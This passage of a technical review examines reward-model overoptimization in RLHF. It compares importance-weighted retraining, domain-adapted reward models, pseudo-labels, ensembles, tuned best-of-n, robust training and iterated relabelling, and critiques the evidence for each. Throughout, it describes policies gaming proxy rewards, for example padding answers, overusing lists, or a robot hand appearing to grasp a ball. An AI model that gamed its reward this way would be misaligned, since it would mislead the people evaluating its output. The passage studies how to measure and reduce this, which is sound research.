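1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the first round every weight is 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses, with a KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of the round.
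3. Reset PPO's value network and optimizer, and return to the first step.

Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, only about 19% longer than the 549 minutes ordinary PPO took on the same number of responses.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. With full importance weights and a new reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

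The language experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold reward model, both to label the training pairs and to measure how often the final responses beat the reference responses in each dataset. The table gives these win rates. The Pythia 6.9B runs used GRPO, and all others used PPO.

| Policy | Task | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
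| Pythia 1B | Summarization | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summarization | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summarization | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summarization | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Short chat answers | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Short chat answers | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. Its three seeds had standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain of 10.7 points is clear. The gain of 28 points for Pythia 2.8B is probably due in large part to a poor PPO run, since direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, reached 64.8% with the same policy.

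The gain over ordinary PPO grew with training. The gold score followed that of ordinary PPO until the first retraining at 100,000 responses, then kept rising while PPO's stagnated. In a single longer run, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate still rose from 57.0% under PPO to 70.4% after three rounds.

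### What the weighting can have contributed

These results show that the whole procedure works, but it also changes things other than the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the changes separately, using Pythia 1B and one seed.

| Run | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value network and optimizer resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
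| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by the two-round method, and about two thirds of the three-round gain. The team does not state how often the reference moved in that run, so it is unclear which version is the fairer comparison. With one seed, the 1.1-point gap to the two-round method could easily be chance, and even the 4.2-point gap to the three-round method would be weak evidence of a real difference.

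The same lead author's later experiments reset the reference without correcting the reward model, so they also suggest that moving the reference is powerful by itself.

The size of the weights gives a more direct answer. The team first divided the current policy's probability by a mixture of the two policies, and then raised the result to a small power:

$$w_{\text{final}} = \left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9, \quad \eta = 0.001,$$

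where $\rho$ is the original weight. The appendix confirms this order. The fraction can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha) = 10$, so the final weight can never exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. This is even lower than the exponent alone would suggest. Very unlikely pairs also keep most of their weight.

| Logarithm of the original weight | −300 | −100 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
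| Final weight | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.002 | 1.002 |

Training depends on how the weights differ between pairs, because scaling them all equally barely affects the optimizer. Suppose the first half of the pairs have a log weight of −50 and the second half have −150. Their final weights are 0.95 and 0.86, so the first half, which is more relevant, gets 52.5% of the total weight instead of 50%. Under the original weights, the second half would have received almost none of the total.

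The appendix justifies the exponent on the grounds that it roughly gives a geometric mean of the per-token ratios in the chat task, where answers have 106 tokens. But for a pair of such answers, a geometric mean requires an exponent of $1/212$, or about 0.005, which is about five times the chosen exponent.

Stronger weighting made no consistent difference either. Without the mixture step, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The weighting is no longer mild at 0.03, where the weights in the example above would differ by a factor of 20. If correcting for policy shift were the main source of the gain, the win rate would probably show some trend as the exponent increased, but single runs are too noisy to rule out a trend.

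Retraining may also help because a second reward model, even one trained on the same data, won't make exactly the same mistakes as the first. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model must then give up any tricks that the second doesn't reward. Retraining on the same schedule with every weight set to 1 would control for this, but Ackermann and colleagues did not run that experiment. Their language experiments therefore support the combination of retraining and importance weighting, while the evidence for importance weighting itself comes mainly from the toy problem.

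### Domain-invariant reward models

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), trains a critic to tell source and target data apart. It measures the difference between the domains by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, this distance remains finite and informative when the two distributions don't overlap, as with English and Korean text.

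Let $d$ be the critic's score for a prompt and response, computed from the language model's internal representation. Training solves

$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{critic}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla d\rVert - 1)^2\big].$$

The critic is trained to give source data higher scores than target data. The last term keeps the critic's scores from changing too steeply, which makes the score difference an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The language model is trained to shrink that difference, which requires no labels, and to minimize the usual Bradley-Terry loss on labelled source pairs.

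Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{source}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1.$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response in a pair. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and $K$ is the maximum rate at which the reward model's score can change. The two terms on the right correspond to the two training losses.

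The theorem places no condition on the true reward, and the proof never uses it. But the bound can fail without such a condition. For example, suppose responses lie on a line and the reward model's score is 10 times the position, so $K = 10$. In the source domain, people compare responses at 0 and 1 and prefer the one at 1, so the source error is almost zero. In the target domain, they compare responses at 0.01 and 1.01 and prefer the one at 0.01. The domains are 0.01 apart, so the bound on the target error is about 0.05, but the actual error is almost 1.

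Unlabelled text cannot reveal such a reversal, because the responses look nearly the same and only the preferences have changed. The bound holds only with an added assumption, for example that similar pairs of responses have the same winner in both domains. That assumption probably holds more often for a translation than for a change of subject.

A few labels may not solve the problem of changed preferences either. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that uses a new person's comparisons to predict their other choices without retraining. The paper proves that for some people the predictions remain wrong even with unlimited comparisons. In its model, adding the time people took to choose makes correct adaptation possible, because response time indicates how strong a preference is.

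Among these studies, only DIAL's accuracy results compare a source-only reward model, one adapted without target labels, and one trained on target labels. The table averages over the datasets in each setting. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human essay grades.

| Setting | Source-only | Adapted | Target-labelled | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
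| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% | All |
| Formal to ordinary Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 57% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 49% |
| Short arguments to full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 14% |

Adaptation worked best when only the language changed, and it recovered little when the task became both longer and harder. The third setting has no real domain shift, because the labelled examples and the full dataset come from the same source. Wu and Choudhury evaluated checkpoints every 1,000 steps but do not say how they chose among them. If they used target labels to choose, the results would be somewhat too favourable.

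Another experiment suggests that adaptation can remove a misleading feature. The reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, such as a vegetable in a list of desserts. A model trained only on desserts could succeed by learning to prefer anything that isn't a dessert, but that rule doesn't help with a list of sauces. Across 20 pairs of food categories, adaptation raised average target accuracy from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%. But if the target task reversed the roles of fruit and vegetables, the model could match the two categories and keep the old rule.

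### A fixed target and a moving policy

The DIAL bound applies to one fixed target distribution. During optimization, the target is the distribution of the policy's current responses, which depends on the reward model. After each update, the bound still applies only to the old responses and does not limit the distance to the new ones.

Adapting again after each update realigns the reward model with the latest responses, but always one step late. It can also introduce errors. Suppose half the source responses are good, while the improved policy writes good responses 90% of the time. If the model makes the two sets of representations indistinguishable, it has to give both sets the same distribution of scores. At least 40 of every 100 policy responses would then be good ones that look like bad source responses. This problem gets worse as the policy improves. DIAL gives the matching term a weight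 of only 0.01, which probably reduces the effect.

Wu and Choudhury tested repeated adaptation in one PPO experiment. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy for 20 epochs on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each epoch, the policy generated one response to every prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those responses. The true reward came from a separate Llama model that classified each response as an answer or a refusal.

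With adaptation, the true reward rose faster and the policy did better on held-out prompts, averaged over three seeds. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about heavy optimization. The paper reports neither KL divergence nor proxy reward, so readers can't tell whether proxy and true reward began to diverge. The adapted reward model also received extra training every epoch, and there was no control run in which the ordinary reward model received the same amount.

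Most importantly, the adaptation in this test corrected for policy shift. The source data were old responses, and the target data were new responses to the same kind of prompt. The Korean, Thai and Chinese reward models, which had the strongest domain-shift results, were never used to train a policy.

Other researchers have used reward models from one language to align policies in another. Wu and Choudhury cite *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) as showing strong cross-lingual transfer without any adaptation. That work supports using a source-only proxy in a new language, but it also means that adapting the reward model to that language may bring little improvement.

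### Pseudo-labels for a new domain

In a domain-shift study published in January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues trained reward models on pseudo-labelled pairs, in which a larger model's answer is always labelled as better than the dataset's reference answer. They then used PPO and GRPO to optimize policies in the target domain. GPT-5 Nano judged how often the policies' answers beat the reference answers.

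When Llama 3.1 8B moved from Reddit posts to news articles, its target win rate under GRPO was 58.8% with a source-trained reward model and 80.2% with a pseudo-labelled one. The second policy had also started from a version fine-tuned on the larger model's answers, and this fine-tuning explains the gain.

| Policy and training | News win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 36.1% |
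| Llama, then GRPO with a source-trained reward model | 58.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the larger model's news summaries | 83.4% |
| Llama, then GRPO with a pseudo-labelled reward model | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuned on the larger model's news summaries | 70.5% |
| OLMo 3, then GRPO with a pseudo-labelled reward model | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3, then PPO with a pseudo-labelled reward model | 60.9% |

Imitation alone did better than imitation followed by optimization in all three comparisons. The declines of 3.2 and 1.6 points under GRPO may be noise. The 9.6-point decline under PPO is larger, but PPO also performed poorly elsewhere in the study, so unstable training is as likely a cause as overoptimization. Each run has only one endpoint, so the results don't show whether the win rate rose before it fell.

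The same problem affects the safety results. With Llama, 39.5% of responses to prompts about violence were safe after GRPO with a source-trained reward model, compared with 95.6% after GRPO with a pseudo-labelled one. But with OLMo 3, fine-tuning on the larger model's answers already gave 95.6%, and GRPO added only 0.4 points.

To control for domain, Karouzos and colleagues had the larger model answer Reddit prompts instead of news prompts and fine-tuned Llama on those answers. The news win rate rose only from 36.1% to 44.2%, compared with 83.4% after fine-tuning on answers to news prompts. Using answers to prompts from the target domain therefore mattered much more than the general quality of the larger model's writing.

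The evaluation could miss overoptimization, because the judge compares policies with the same kind of reference answer that the pseudo-labels mark as worse, and it may also favour the larger model's style. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled policy's summaries opened with "The article discusses" and then said what the author argues or recommends. The larger model used this template at almost the same rate, but only about 0.2% of the human references did. The result would be easier to interpret if the gold model had not supplied the pseudo-labels and if the evaluation checked how often such templates appear.

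Pseudo-labels can also address policy shift. Reward learning on policy, a 2024 method, samples responses from the partly trained policy, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a version of it as a baseline. For each prompt, the policy generates ten responses and another model groups them by meaning. If the largest group has at least four responses, one of them becomes the preferred answer and a response from another group becomes the rejected one.

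This method treats the policy's most common answer as its best. That may work for factual questions, but a policy that has learned a bad behavior produces it often, so the labels could reinforce it. The method scored worse than ordinary PPO under the gold model in three of four comparisons.

| Policy and task | Ordinary PPO | Pseudo-labelled policy samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summarization | 62.9% | 57.1% |
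| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summarization | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% |

The first result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three seeds. In summarization, PPO also trained on more responses than the pseudo-labelled version (300,000 compared with 200,000). Since the original code was not public, the reimplementation may differ from it in important ways.

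### Pre-training a reward model on unlabelled responses

*GRAM*, by Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing an adapted reward model under optimization. They trained a reward model in two stages. It first learned to write both responses to a prompt, using 400,000 response pairs with the preference labels removed, and then learned from labels to predict which response was better. The first stage is meant to teach the model how responses to the same prompt differ.

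The team used each reward model to select among as many as 244 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (about 4.5 nats). A separate oracle reward model, trained on other preference data that resembled the test prompts, scored the selected responses. The oracle score began to fall beyond about 3 nats with the baseline reward models, but not with GRAM. Under PPO, the baselines' oracle scores fell early in training while their proxy scores kept rising, but GRAM's oracle score continued to rise.

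One baseline skipped GRAM's first stage, the unlabelled pre-training. Like GRAM, it judged pairs of responses and used label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of each label. GPT-4 preferred answers from the policy trained against this baseline with PPO to a reference system's answers 8.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the policy trained against GRAM and 4.6% for the policy before PPO. Unlabelled pre-training therefore seems to have helped the reward model under optimization as well as on accuracy tests.

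This is still not a full gold-reward experiment, because the oracle did not label the data that trained the reward models. A gap between proxy and oracle may therefore partly reflect different preferences in the two datasets. The unlabelled pairs were general-purpose data, not data from a chosen target domain, so the optimization results don't show whether a reward model adapted to such a domain would hold up.

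Wang, Gan and colleagues varied the domain of the unlabelled data in an accuracy test. After pre-training on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, each model was trained on 5,000 labelled summary comparisons. Accuracy on summaries was 74.7% when the unlabelled pairs were all summaries, 71.6% when they were general data that included some summaries, and 67.4% when the team had filtered summaries out. A model without pre-training reached 56.5%. Unlabelled text from the target domain improved accuracy, but the team did not optimize policies against these four models.

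### The evidence side by side

The table separates the shift that each policy test addressed from the shifts that the same study examined only through accuracy.

| Study | Shift repaired in the policy test | Gold model | Pressure reached | Did the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, weighted retraining | Policy shift | Yes | Up to 500,000 PPO responses | Yes, but mostly from other changes to training |
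| Ackermann and colleagues, pseudo-labelled samples | Policy shift | Yes | 200,000 PPO responses in summarization | No gain in three of four comparisons |
| Wu and Choudhury | Policy shift | No, a classifier of answers and refusals | 20 PPO epochs, KL not reported | Yes, in one small test |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Domain shift | No, a language model as judge | One endpoint per run | Unclear, and imitation explains most of it |
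| Wang, Gan and colleagues | No specific target domain | Partly, an oracle that did not label the training data | Best-of-244 and PPO | Yes, over the range tested |

None of these studies optimizes policies in a new domain against source-only, adapted and target-labelled proxies while tracking one gold reward as optimization pressure increases. They therefore don't show which of the four curve patterns an adapted reward model follows. The positive results involve correcting for policy shift or improving general training. Only one study adapted reward models to a new domain and then trained policies, and there the reward model's effect can't be separated from that of imitation.

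DIAL's cross-lingual setting would be a good place to run the missing test. Its adapted reward models averaged 66.1% accuracy and its target-labelled ones 65.9%, so an experimenter would not have to weaken either to match them. The experimenter could relabel the data with a gold model, confirm that the accuracies still match, and then run best-of-n on the Korean, Thai and Chinese prompts. This would show whether accuracy gained from unlabelled text lasts as long under selection as the same accuracy gained from labels.

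## Ensembles, cautious selection and fresh labels as comparisons

An adapted reward model takes extra training and tuning, so it is worth using only if its pressure curve is better than those of simpler methods. A developer could instead combine several reward models, select responses more cautiously, train against a range of plausible rewards, or pay for some labels in the target domain.

### Combining several reward models

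An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, usually trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

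The worst-case score is the lowest score any ensemble member gives. The variance-penalized score is the members' mean score minus a penalty for disagreement, with strength $\lambda$ (0.5 in this invented example).

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
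| Bad, overrated by all | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

When the models' scores are averaged, one faulty model can raise a bad response above the sound one. Worst-case and variance-penalized scores prevent this, but no formula for combining the scores helps when all five models make the same mistake.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small proxies under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500. With correct training labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. Gold reward still fell at large n when the ensemble used the mean of its proxies' scores, but not when it used the worst-case or variance-penalized score. Under PPO, those two scores eliminated overoptimization only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2,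 which lowered gold reward considerably.

Worst-case scoring requires the reward models to share a zero point. Each model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest zero point. With best-of-n, the experimenter can correct for this by subtracting each model's average score over the prompt's stored responses from that model's scores.

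### Why ensemble members share errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained T5 language models five times with different seeds and trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of any one size had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate each other's top choices.

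Ensembles from several pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles from one. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Overoptimization under reinforcement learning appeared greater when a separate language model was the judge.

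Pretraining the ensemble members differently did not remove the errors that came from the preference data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member had learned to associate lists and length with quality, so the ensemble rewarded them.

A simple noise model shows how much shared errors matter. If each of $k$ proxies has error variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error variance of their mean is

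$$\frac{s^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)c\big).$$

Adding members cannot reduce the variance of an ensemble's average error below $c s^2$, where $s^2$ is each member's error variance and $c$ is the correlation between members' errors. In the earlier example with normal noise and equal variances, selecting with a single proxy at n = 256 raises gold reward by 2.00 standard deviations. Averaging five proxies raises it by 2.58 if their errors are uncorrelated, 2.24 if the correlation is 0.5, and 2.04 if it is 0.9.

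In a domain test, all source-only proxies are trained on the same source labels, so they probably share most of the errors caused by the change of domain. Averaging them would mainly remove random differences between training runs. Adaptation is meant to reduce the shared errors, so an ensemble of adapted proxies could still improve on a single adapted proxy.

Later results for ensembles are mixed. Wang, Liu and Blanchet found in 2026 that gold reward peaked at 0.94 with a mean ensemble and 1.00 with a variance-penalized one, compared with 1.20 for PPO with a single proxy. Coste and colleagues had instead compared final gold reward, which is higher when an ensemble prevents a late decline. Comparing peaks doesn't measure that benefit.

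In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) combined proxies from successive rounds of training. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did not clearly beat using only the newest proxy. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the worst-case score both did much better. A team testing ensembles should therefore use proxies of the size it intends to deploy.

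### Choosing when to stop

Stopping best-of-n at the right n requires no change to the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues derived the condition that holds at the peak. If $Q(u)$ is the average gold reward of responses at proxy quantile $u$, setting the derivative of gold reward with respect to n to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is positive only above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$, so raising n slightly shifts weight from responses below that quantile to those above it. The responses that gain weight are the top 6% at n = 16 and the top 0.4% at n = 256. Raising n helps only while these responses have higher gold scores, on average, than those that lose weight.

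Their procedure, HedgeTune, solves the equation using a calibration set with both proxy and gold scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which samples one of the n responses, with higher probability for those with higher proxy scores. In a synthetic test where the proxy scores were wrong only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

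Theory also supports tuning n. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate when the proxy rarely misranks pairs of responses from the starting policy. They also propose a variant that penalizes raising a response's probability above a set multiple of its probability under the starting policy. With suitable settings, this variant's guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

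A developer who has no gold scores for calibration could ask people to compare the best-of-16 and best-of-64 responses to each prompt. With 300 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 56% win rate from a tie, but not a 52% one.

### Penalizing unusual responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a selection method that needs no preference labels. The team trained a small network, $P$, to predict the reward model's internal representation, $T$, of ordinary responses from the policy. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so the selection score subtracts it:

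$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

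The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. On the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and the more varied tasks of BigBench-Hard, the team got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response. In those domains, the penalty worked by overriding the reward model's poor ranking and did not make the model more accurate. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because in the team's example the penalty favoured an answer in the required format over one without it.

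This penalty is the closest competitor to an adapted proxy, since both can use unlabelled target responses. But the penalty can't correct a proxy that overrates a common kind of response, because the predictor will score that response as familiar.

### Training against plausible reward errors

Robust training looks for a policy that does well even if the proxy's scores are somewhat wrong. For one prompt, let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$, $r_i$ its proxy score, and $\delta$ the largest total error considered plausible. Standard distributionally robust optimization maximizes the policy's reward in the worst case:

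$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The worst case is an overestimate of the policy's most common response, so this method spreads probability over several responses. Wang, Liu and Blanchet minimize regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same errors. The worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i.$$

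Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and $\delta$ is 1. Ordinary optimization would always choose the top response. Standard robust optimization splits the probability equally between the top two, while minimizing regret gives them 70% and 30%. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that their regret-minimizing method does at least as well as the standard robust one when the proxy ranks every response correctly. But ordinary optimization would do at least as well as either in that case, so the theorem doesn't show that robust training is better than ordinary training.

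Their practical version adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO and increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The table shows results averaged over five seeds, with a proxy that agreed with gold on 85.7% of pairs.

| Training method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based robust training | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
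| Variance-penalized ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
| Mean ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 | 33 |

The benefit depends on how the bonus is assigned. A version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response peaked at 1.17, below ordinary GRPO. The initial $\delta$ also came from gold scores, which a developer without target labels would not have.

The methods hardly differed with the team's strongest proxy, which had 95.2% agreement, so the gain seen with the 85.7% proxy may not hold for proxies of different quality. Wu and Choudhury's adapted cross-lingual reward models were only 66.1% accurate, below the team's weakest proxy (73.6%), though they were measured on different data.

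### What fresh labels should add

Developers can also collect labels on the responses of a partly trained policy, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, to predict the benefit. They split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and assumed that every round has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes $R(d/k)$, and the total is

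$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Relabelling therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The $\alpha$ term stays the same, so in this model fresh labels do not offset the ordinary noise that lowers the initial slope.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.79, when $d = 4.48$ (20 nats). Covering the same distance in two rounds gives a gold reward of 3.04, and covering it in four gives 4.28.

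These gains are suspiciously large. Because $R_k(d) = k\,R(d/k)$, the formula implies that four rounds, each run to its own peak, would give four times the gold reward of one round. But a policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, increasing the number of labels from 100,000 to 400,000 with $p = 0.01$ raises the label part of the bound by only 9%. Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail when $k$ is too large, because the curve does not hold at very short distances.

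### What iterated training achieved

Wolf and colleagues tested relabelling over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most settings with eight seeds.

In the first round, gold reward dropped below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

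Training each proxy on all the labels so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round this meant training on 4,000 pairs. Training on only the newest 1,000 pairs, or on a mixture of 1,000 old and new pairs, also clearly beat the first round, which suggests that fresh labels help even when the training set stays the same size. Wolf and colleagues did not compare four rounds with labelling 4,000 of the starting policy's pairs at once, so the study doesn't show whether collecting labels in rounds is the better use of a fixed number of labels.

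Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. But their rounds ran well past the peak, and the formula predicts a benefit only for short rounds. In the worked example, a round that goes beyond 148 nats lowers gold reward. A proper test of the formula would stop each round before its peak.

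### A fair comparison with adaptation

The English-to-German design can include these alternatives. Suppose the developer can collect 500 labels beyond the original 20,000 English ones. Methods that use no German labels get 500 more English labels, so the total is the same for every method.

| Method | English labels | German labels | Use of the German labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only proxy | 20,500 | 0 | – |
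| Ensemble of source-only proxies | 20,500 | 0 | – |
| Source-only proxy with penalty for unusual responses | 20,500 | 0 | – |
| Adapted proxy | 20,500 | 0 | – |
| Source-only proxy with tuned n | 20,000 | 500 | Choosing n |
| Proxy trained on both languages | 20,000 | 500 | Training |
| Relabelled proxy | 20,000 | 500 | Training, in two rounds of 250 |
| Adapted proxy with German labels | 20,000 | 500 | Training |

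All methods start from the same policy and select from the same 256,000 German responses, with n up to 256. For the relabelled proxy, the gold model first labels 250 pairs from the starting policy. After the proxy is retrained, the gold model labels 250 pairs of responses that the new proxy scores highly. These pairs should come from the German training prompts, so that the test prompts remain unseen.

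Five hundred German labels make up only 2.4% of the training data, so they may have little effect unless they are used last in training or given extra weight. Cross-validation within the 500 can choose between these two methods without more labels. Five proxies make only one ensemble of five, so measuring how much ensembles vary takes more training runs. Training 25 proxies gives five separate ensembles. At the speed Wang, Du and colleagues reported, the 20 extra proxies would take about 17 hours.

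The experimenter can then run reinforcement learning with the most promising methods, and also with robust training against the source-only proxy. Each method should get the same total number of policy updates, including those in relabelling rounds, and KL should always be measured from the original policy. The settings for robust training must be chosen using English data or the same 500 German labels.

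The experimenter can also measure the benefit of adaptation in labels. This involves training the two-language proxy with 100, 200, 300 and 500 German labels and finding how many it needs to match the adapted proxy's gold reward at n = 16, 64 and 256. If matching the adapted proxy takes 300 labels at n = 16 but only 100 at n = 256, the advantage of adaptation over labelling shrinks as optimization pressure increases. At two minutes per comparison, 300 labels would take ten hours, which a developer can weigh against the effort of adapting the model.

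## How far a gold model can stand in for people

Every comparison so far has used the gold score as the truth. Developers want answers that people find good, but a gold model only approximates human judgement. A pressure curve can therefore measure gold reward accurately and still mislead developers.

### What the gold score leaves out

A reward model trained on human choices learns what labellers picked, which isn't always what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They say the main limitation of their work is that the synthetic setup captures only the mismatch between proxy and gold, not the gap between labels and intent.

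They also warn that synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because different reward models are substantially correlated, so the gold and proxy models may share mistakes.

A heavily optimized policy may also write answers unlike anything in the gold model's training data. The policy isn't trained on the gold model's scores, so gold errors unrelated to the proxy's tend to average out over many prompts, unless they affect all the answers from late in optimization in the same way. If the gold model underrates an unfamiliar style, its scores can fall even when quality hasn't, and if it overrates that style, its scores can hide a real decline.

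### How a shared bias hides overoptimization

Suppose people judge an answer by its useful content and subtract 0.2 points for every 100 words of padding, while the gold model adds 0.2 points for the same padding and the proxy adds 0.4.

| Pressure | Useful content | Words of padding | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.6 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
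| Medium | 0.9 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Heavy | 1.0 | 300 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Very heavy | 1.0 | 500 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The answers' value to people peaks at medium pressure and ends no higher than it started, while gold reward rises throughout. The final capture index is 0.33 when computed from gold reward, but it would be 1 if computed from the value to people.

The same bias can also reverse a comparison between proxies. Suppose adaptation stops the proxy from rewarding padding, and the resulting policy writes answers with a content score of 1.0 and no padding. People and the gold model both score these answers 1.0. But the gold model gives the heavily padded answers 2.0, so the experiment would make adaptation look harmful.

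### Pressure curves from human labels

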